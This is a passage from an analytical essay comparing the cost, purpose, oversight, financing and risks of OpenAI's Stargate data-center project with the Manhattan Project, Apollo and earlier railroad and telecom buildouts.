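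Comparing a company's revenue with a government's budget is somewhat unfair, because a growing company builds for the customers it expects to have and can spread the cost over the life of a lease. *‘Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question.’* (Thompson, 2026) cited reports that OpenAI was adding $1 billion in annualized revenue every week, a pace that would add $52 billion in a year. Even so, the government could have lost everything NASA spent on Apollo and still paid its bills, while OpenAI can't meet its commitments unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate.

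### The whole industry

Many comparisons use all spending on AI instead of Stargate's alone, which makes the older projects look small. In the best known, *This Is How the AI Bubble Will Pop* (October 2025), the journalist Derek Thompson wrote that tech companies were funding a new Apollo program "not every 10 years, but every 10 months". He compared about $300 billion for Apollo with about $400 billion a year for AI, which works out to nine months.

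Spending has since risen sharply. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026. At that rate, the four companies spend as much as the Apollo program cost about every five months. They spent over $515 billion in the first nine months of the year, more than Stargate's partners pledged to spend over four years. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also includes as much as $88 billion for SpaceX, which owns xAI, bringing the total to as much as $828 billion.

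Thompson's comparison adjusts Apollo's cost for inflation but not for economic growth. Scaled to the 2025 economy, Apollo would cost about $940 billion. The four companies would take around fifteen months to spend that much at their 2026 rate, compared with more than two years at their October 2025 rate. Not all of their spending is for AI, and some of it is outside the United States. Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter of 2026.

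Even with those reservations, the industry has passed both historical peaks by a wide margin:

- Understanding AI (2025) calculated that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle spent 0.82 percent of American GDP in 2024 and 1.28 percent in the second quarter of 2025.
- The four companies' plans for 2026 come to about 2.4 percent of the previous year's GDP, six times the peak share of either the Manhattan Project or Apollo.
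- Torsten Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, reported that forecasters expected about 3 percent a year from 2027 to 2029.

In March 2026 Thompson went further, using a chart of Cembalest's to argue that AI was taking a larger share of GDP than the combined peak-year shares of the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the interstate highways, the electricity boom of the 1940s and the main public works of the 1930s. The sum gives a sense of scale, though the peaks fell in different decades and the country never paid for them all at once.

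The $1.6 trillion reportedly invested in AI since 2013 is a less useful figure. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS* (2026) credits it to Reuters and compares it with $36 billion for the Manhattan Project and $250 billion to $300 billion for Apollo. According to Times Kuwait, the figure comes from Stanford University's AI Index and covers corporate investment from 2013 to 2024. It is a poor match for the cost of a construction program because the index counts mergers and share purchases, which don't necessarily fund building. The total also stops just before Stargate began, so it includes none of the $500 billion.

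### The measures side by side

The table returns to Stargate alone and assumes that the partners spend the full pledge on schedule.

| Measure | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Stargate | Stargate ÷ Manhattan | Stargate ÷ Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Then-year dollars | $1.89–2.2 billion | $25.8 billion | $500 billion | 227–265 | 19 |
| 2025 dollars, CPI | about $36 billion | about $250 billion (BGR: $189 billion) | $500 billion | 14 | 2 (BGR: 2.6) |
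| 2025 dollars, NASA New Start Index | not applicable | $309 billion | $500 billion | not applicable | 1.6 |
| Total, scaled to 2025 GDP | $255–297 billion | about $940 billion | $500 billion | 1.7–2 | 0.5 |
| Average year, share of GDP | about 0.2% | about 0.2% | 0.41% | about 2 | about 2 |
| Most expensive year, share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Burden on the payer | 1% of federal spending at the peak | 2.2% of federal spending at the peak | average year over twice OpenAI's revenue as of January 2026 | not comparable | not comparable |

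## Is Stargate the same kind of undertaking?

In 2009 some American policymakers wanted a crash program of energy research and cited the Manhattan Project and Apollo as models. The Congressional Research Service tested the idea by comparing the two projects with federal energy research. Besides funding, it looked at the threat people perceived, the clarity of the goal and the customer for the technology. Energy research differed from both projects on all three. The same criteria can be applied to Stargate.

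### Threat, goal and customer

Rivalry with a foreign power drove both older projects. The Army built the atomic bomb because it feared a German one, and Congress decided to fund Apollo only in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first human into space. Stargate's backers talk about China in much the same way. *The Stargate Project* (Glover, 2025) quotes Trump calling China a competitor and adding, "We want it to be in this country." The Department of Energy (2026) promised that the Ohio campus would help the United States "win the AI race".

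Unlike the Manhattan Project and Apollo, Stargate could exist without a foreign threat. Washington would have had little reason to pay for a bomb in 1942 or a Moon landing in 1961 without an enemy to compete against. OpenAI would still want data centers if China had no AI industry. It said it leased the Ohio site because of its expected model-training needs and "growing demand for our products". The rivalry with China helps the partners get permits and federal land, but they are counting on customers to pay the rent.

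Stargate's goal is much less clear than those of the older projects. Apollo had five official goals, including scientific exploration and "preeminence in space", but everyone knew that the landing came first and could see when NASA had achieved it. Trump's stated goal for Stargate, as Just Security recorded it, was "physical and virtual infrastructure" for the next advances in AI, which means capacity for almost any use. AGI is the closest equivalent to the Moon landing, but Goldman pointed out that nobody agrees on its definition. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, complained that nobody had described what daily life with AGI would be like either.

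The targets outsiders can check are therefore $500 billion and 10 gigawatts, both of which measure inputs. Stargate also has no natural end. Spending on the Manhattan Project and Apollo rose and then fell quickly because each had a job to finish. According to Deutscher, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said OpenAI can have the Ohio site "upgraded repeatedly" with each generation of chips.

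The customer is also different. The government wanted the bomb and the Moon landing for itself and never had to sell either. In Ohio the customer is OpenAI, which has to find paying users. The Department of Energy says the campus could also support defense and research on fusion, but that statement does not commit the government to buying anything.

Stargate is closer to energy research than to the Manhattan Project or Apollo in its goal and its customers. The Congressional Research Service warned that new energy technology would succeed only if it sold. It cited the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal body that backed large energy projects too risky for industry and ended in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen. Stargate faces a similar danger, since every data center could work as designed and still lose money if computing became cheap enough.

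### Ownership and oversight

Nobody has authority over all of Stargate as General Groves had over the Manhattan Project. According to Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners*, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank disagreed about who would own the sites and control the systems. One of Stargate's first shareholders, MGX, invests for a foreign state. The Manhattan Project's foreign partners, Britain and Canada, were wartime allies rather than shareholders hoping for a profit.

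Stargate's American rivals have similar ambitions. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers to create "superintelligence".

Government ownership did not guarantee oversight of the Manhattan Project. The Congressional Research Service cites Groves's account that the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting sites. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department a "blank check" while remaining "completely in the dark". Apollo was far more open, with public budgets and televised launches. Stargate falls between the two. Residents can fight its permits at public hearings and reporters can tour the sites, but Congress does not vote on its budget each year and so lacks that opportunity to ask what OpenAI is training there.

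The government could have more influence in Ohio. The Department of Energy is leasing federal land to an affiliate of SB Energy, and a trade agreement with Japan is to fund the gas-fired power. The trade publication Baxtel reported that the United States government would own the gas plant. The commitments the department has published cover electricity, transmission lines, cleanup and payments to the community, but not the AI that OpenAI would train on the site.

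Competition makes it harder to put safety first. A government running the country's only project can delay a risky step without losing ground to a domestic rival, but OpenAI can't. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote at the launch that AI companies had little interest in preparing society because they were "busy trying to beat each other". But outsiders could not check the judgment of a secret government monopoly.

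### Who bears a loss

If the bomb had failed, taxpayers would have lost about $2 billion on a project most of them had never heard of. Stargate's losses would fall first on shareholders and lenders. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) explains that AI developers such as OpenAI have no public credit rating, so they depend on the credit of larger companies. These arrangements shift the risk without reducing it. They can also hide it, because companies may not have to show long leases and guarantees on their balance sheets until years later.

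SoftBank is the most exposed of the founders. It has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI for a stake of about 13 percent, according to *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* (Singh, 2026). It has also borrowed $10 billion on terms linked to the value of OpenAI's shares, and OpenAI is the tenant of its data centers in Texas and Ohio. A sharp fall in OpenAI's value would shrink SoftBank's investment and could force it to find more cash for the loan while its main tenant might be struggling to pay rent.

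SoftBank has already booked a $3.73 billion loss on U.S. power generation equipment. EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026) attributes most of the loss to advance payments that SoftBank can't recover after changing its plans for AI data centers. Wilkins (2026), in *SoftBank Loses $7 Billion*, reported that SoftBank first connected the equipment to Ohio and then called the loss "completely unrelated" to its business there. Private investors paid for this change of plan, though the loss doesn't show that Stargate is failing.

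The public could still end up paying part of the cost if Stargate fails. Woods (2026) warns in *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Who Gets the Bill?* that somebody must keep paying for transmission lines even if demand for AI never comes. In Ohio, SB Energy has promised to pay for the power plants and lines whether it uses the electricity or not. That promise depends on SB Energy, and perhaps its parent SoftBank, staying solvent.

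Protection varies elsewhere. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School predicts in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* that after a crash, some utilities would ask regulators to let them recover their costs from all customers. Nearly 30 states had proposed or approved separate rates for large users such as data centers. Matthew Sherer of the Open Markets Institute is more worried about federal rescues and, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse them.

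### Epoch AI's definition

Stargate fails two of the three conditions in Epoch AI's definition of an AI Manhattan Project, because the government did not start it and it does not pool private computing. Its pledged spending would meet the third condition, a similar share of GDP, but the pledge is still a plan. The lack of pooling matters a good deal because Epoch AI estimated that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing.

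Stargate's planned power capacity is closer to that of a national project than the definition suggests. Epoch AI calculated that a national project would need 7.4 gigawatts to run the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projects more than 9 gigawatts across seven American sites by 2029, though only 0.6 gigawatts were running in April 2026. Stargate could therefore end up with more power than the hypothetical national project, but later and spread over several states.

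The government can also move faster. Epoch AI assumed that a national project would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put orders for national defense ahead of others. The Manhattan Project had similar priority for scarce materials. Stargate's developers in New Mexico have had to wait for an air quality permit.

### Factories and laboratories

Glover objected that Stargate, unlike the two older projects, builds infrastructure for individual companies and does not directly fund specific breakthroughs. But the Manhattan Project was also mostly construction, which is the best argument that Stargate resembles it.

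Wellerstein found that about 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending went to plants that produced material for bombs. The Los Alamos laboratory received 4 percent. K-25, a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost $512 million, about seven times as much as the laboratory. Another breakdown classifies 73 percent of all costs as "plant", which probably means construction and other one-off purchases, and the rest as operations.

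Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that scientists alone could not have made the bomb. German physicists were not far behind in theory, but according to Wellerstein, Germany never came close to a bomb mainly because it had no industrial program to build one.

Stargate's founders are also betting that a lack of industrial capacity is holding the researchers back from their goal. In Van Nieuwerburgh's example of a 200-megawatt AI campus costing $8.2 billion, computing equipment accounts for $5.6 billion. OpenAI has its own researchers, so it is fairer to compare the whole Manhattan Project with OpenAI and Stargate combined. In that comparison, the data centers correspond to Oak Ridge and OpenAI's research teams to Los Alamos. OpenAI has already trained a leading model at Abilene.

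The likeness is weaker once the plants are running. Oak Ridge made uranium for bombs, whereas Stargate's data centers can both train new models and answer ChatGPT users' questions. Stargate becomes more like an ordinary utility as more of its capacity goes to customers. According to Fortune, one speaker at Abilene told reporters that all the planned sites together would not meet even the demand for ChatGPT. OpenAI gave both training and products as reasons for the Ohio lease but did not say how it would divide the capacity between them.

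### How certain the science was

Goldman played down the guesswork behind the bomb by calling the science "well-understood". Wartime accounts published by Wellerstein show how much that guesswork cost. Besides K-25, the Army paid for two more uranium plants, an electromagnetic one for $478 million and a thermal one for $16 million. It spent another $27 million on heavy water in case graphite did not work in the plutonium reactors, then barely used it.

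Stargate faces a different kind of uncertainty. Engineers know how to build a data center, even if power and permits delay them, but they have no theory of how much computing would produce AGI, whereas a physicist in 1942 could at least say what a successful bomb would do.

Progress since January 2025 has made the bet look better. In October 2026 OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematical problem open since 1991. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warned in late 2025 that marketing had "vastly overrated" AI, but that now looks too pessimistic about what the technology can do. Its warning about money is harder to dismiss, because revenue from models that can prove theorems may not cover the cost of their data centers.

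### How long the plant stays useful

AI chips usually lose their economic value within a few years, according to Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, cited in the Bulletin. Epoch AI spreads their cost over four years. If two thirds of Stargate's $500 billion buys equipment that lasts that long, replacing it would cost more than $80 billion a year. This rough estimate may be too high, since old chips can do simpler work and new ones do more for the same price. Still, the Ohio lease runs for 20 years, long enough for about five generations of chips.

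Enrichment plants can last much longer than chips. K-25 operated until 1964, and the former plant at the Ohio site enriched uranium from the 1950s until 2001. But some of the wartime machinery became obsolete as quickly as chips do. The Army closed the thermal plant in 1945 and most of the electromagnetic plant by the end of 1946, because K-25 did the work more cheaply. The electromagnetic plant had taken about a quarter of the Manhattan Project's money and was largely obsolete within three years.

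The Army could afford this because the electromagnetic plant had already enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and nobody expected the plant to earn money. OpenAI and the companies that lease data centers to it need their equipment to pay for itself before it goes out of date.

### Railways and telecoms

Private investors have financed whole networks before, and some of those networks cost far more relative to the economy than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. Van Nieuwerburgh compares the projected AI buildout with four earlier ones, one of which, the interstate highway system, was a government program.

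| Buildout in the United States | Period | Average yearly share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| AI, all companies (projected) | 2025–2032 | 2.8% |
| Railroads | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Telecoms and fiber | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |

The AI figure is probably near the upper limit. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes companies will add 200 gigawatts of data centers, the most that announced and planned projects could provide, at a total cost of $8.2 trillion. Stargate's pledge is about 6 percent of that, which makes it comparable to one large railroad company rather than the whole railroad boom.

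The railroads fit Stargate's finances much better than the two government projects. Railroad companies competed, borrowed heavily and built for traffic they hoped would come. AI companies are also borrowing more, according to *Financing the AI boom*, a paper by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) for the Bank for International Settlements.

When several companies build for the same future customers, they can easily build too much. American railroads laid 33,000 miles of track between 1868 and 1871, often in remote areas, and the boom ended in the crash of 1873. Ahamed (2026), who has written a book about that boom, is "genuinely frightened" by its similarity to AI. In telecoms, companies were using only 2.7 percent of the fiber-optic lines when the industry crashed in 2002.

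Investors lost heavily in both crashes, but the track and cable remained. After the telecoms crash, new internet companies bought fiber cheaply, and it lasted for decades. An AI crash would leave less behind, because about two thirds of the money goes on equipment that ages quickly. The buildings and power supply would last longer. Peskoe thinks long-distance transmission lines would be useful in many possible futures, though much of the local equipment would not.

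Railroads are a poor guide to Stargate's strategic purpose. They mattered to governments too, and Congress gave some of them land, but their investors wanted traffic, and a line without it was a failure. If Stargate's founders are right about AGI and national security, reaching AGI first could be worth a great deal to the United States even if the data centers never repaid their lenders. Success could also be dangerous. Goldman cites Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of AI research, who fears that the technology could threaten humanity, and the history of railroad finance is little help in judging that risk.
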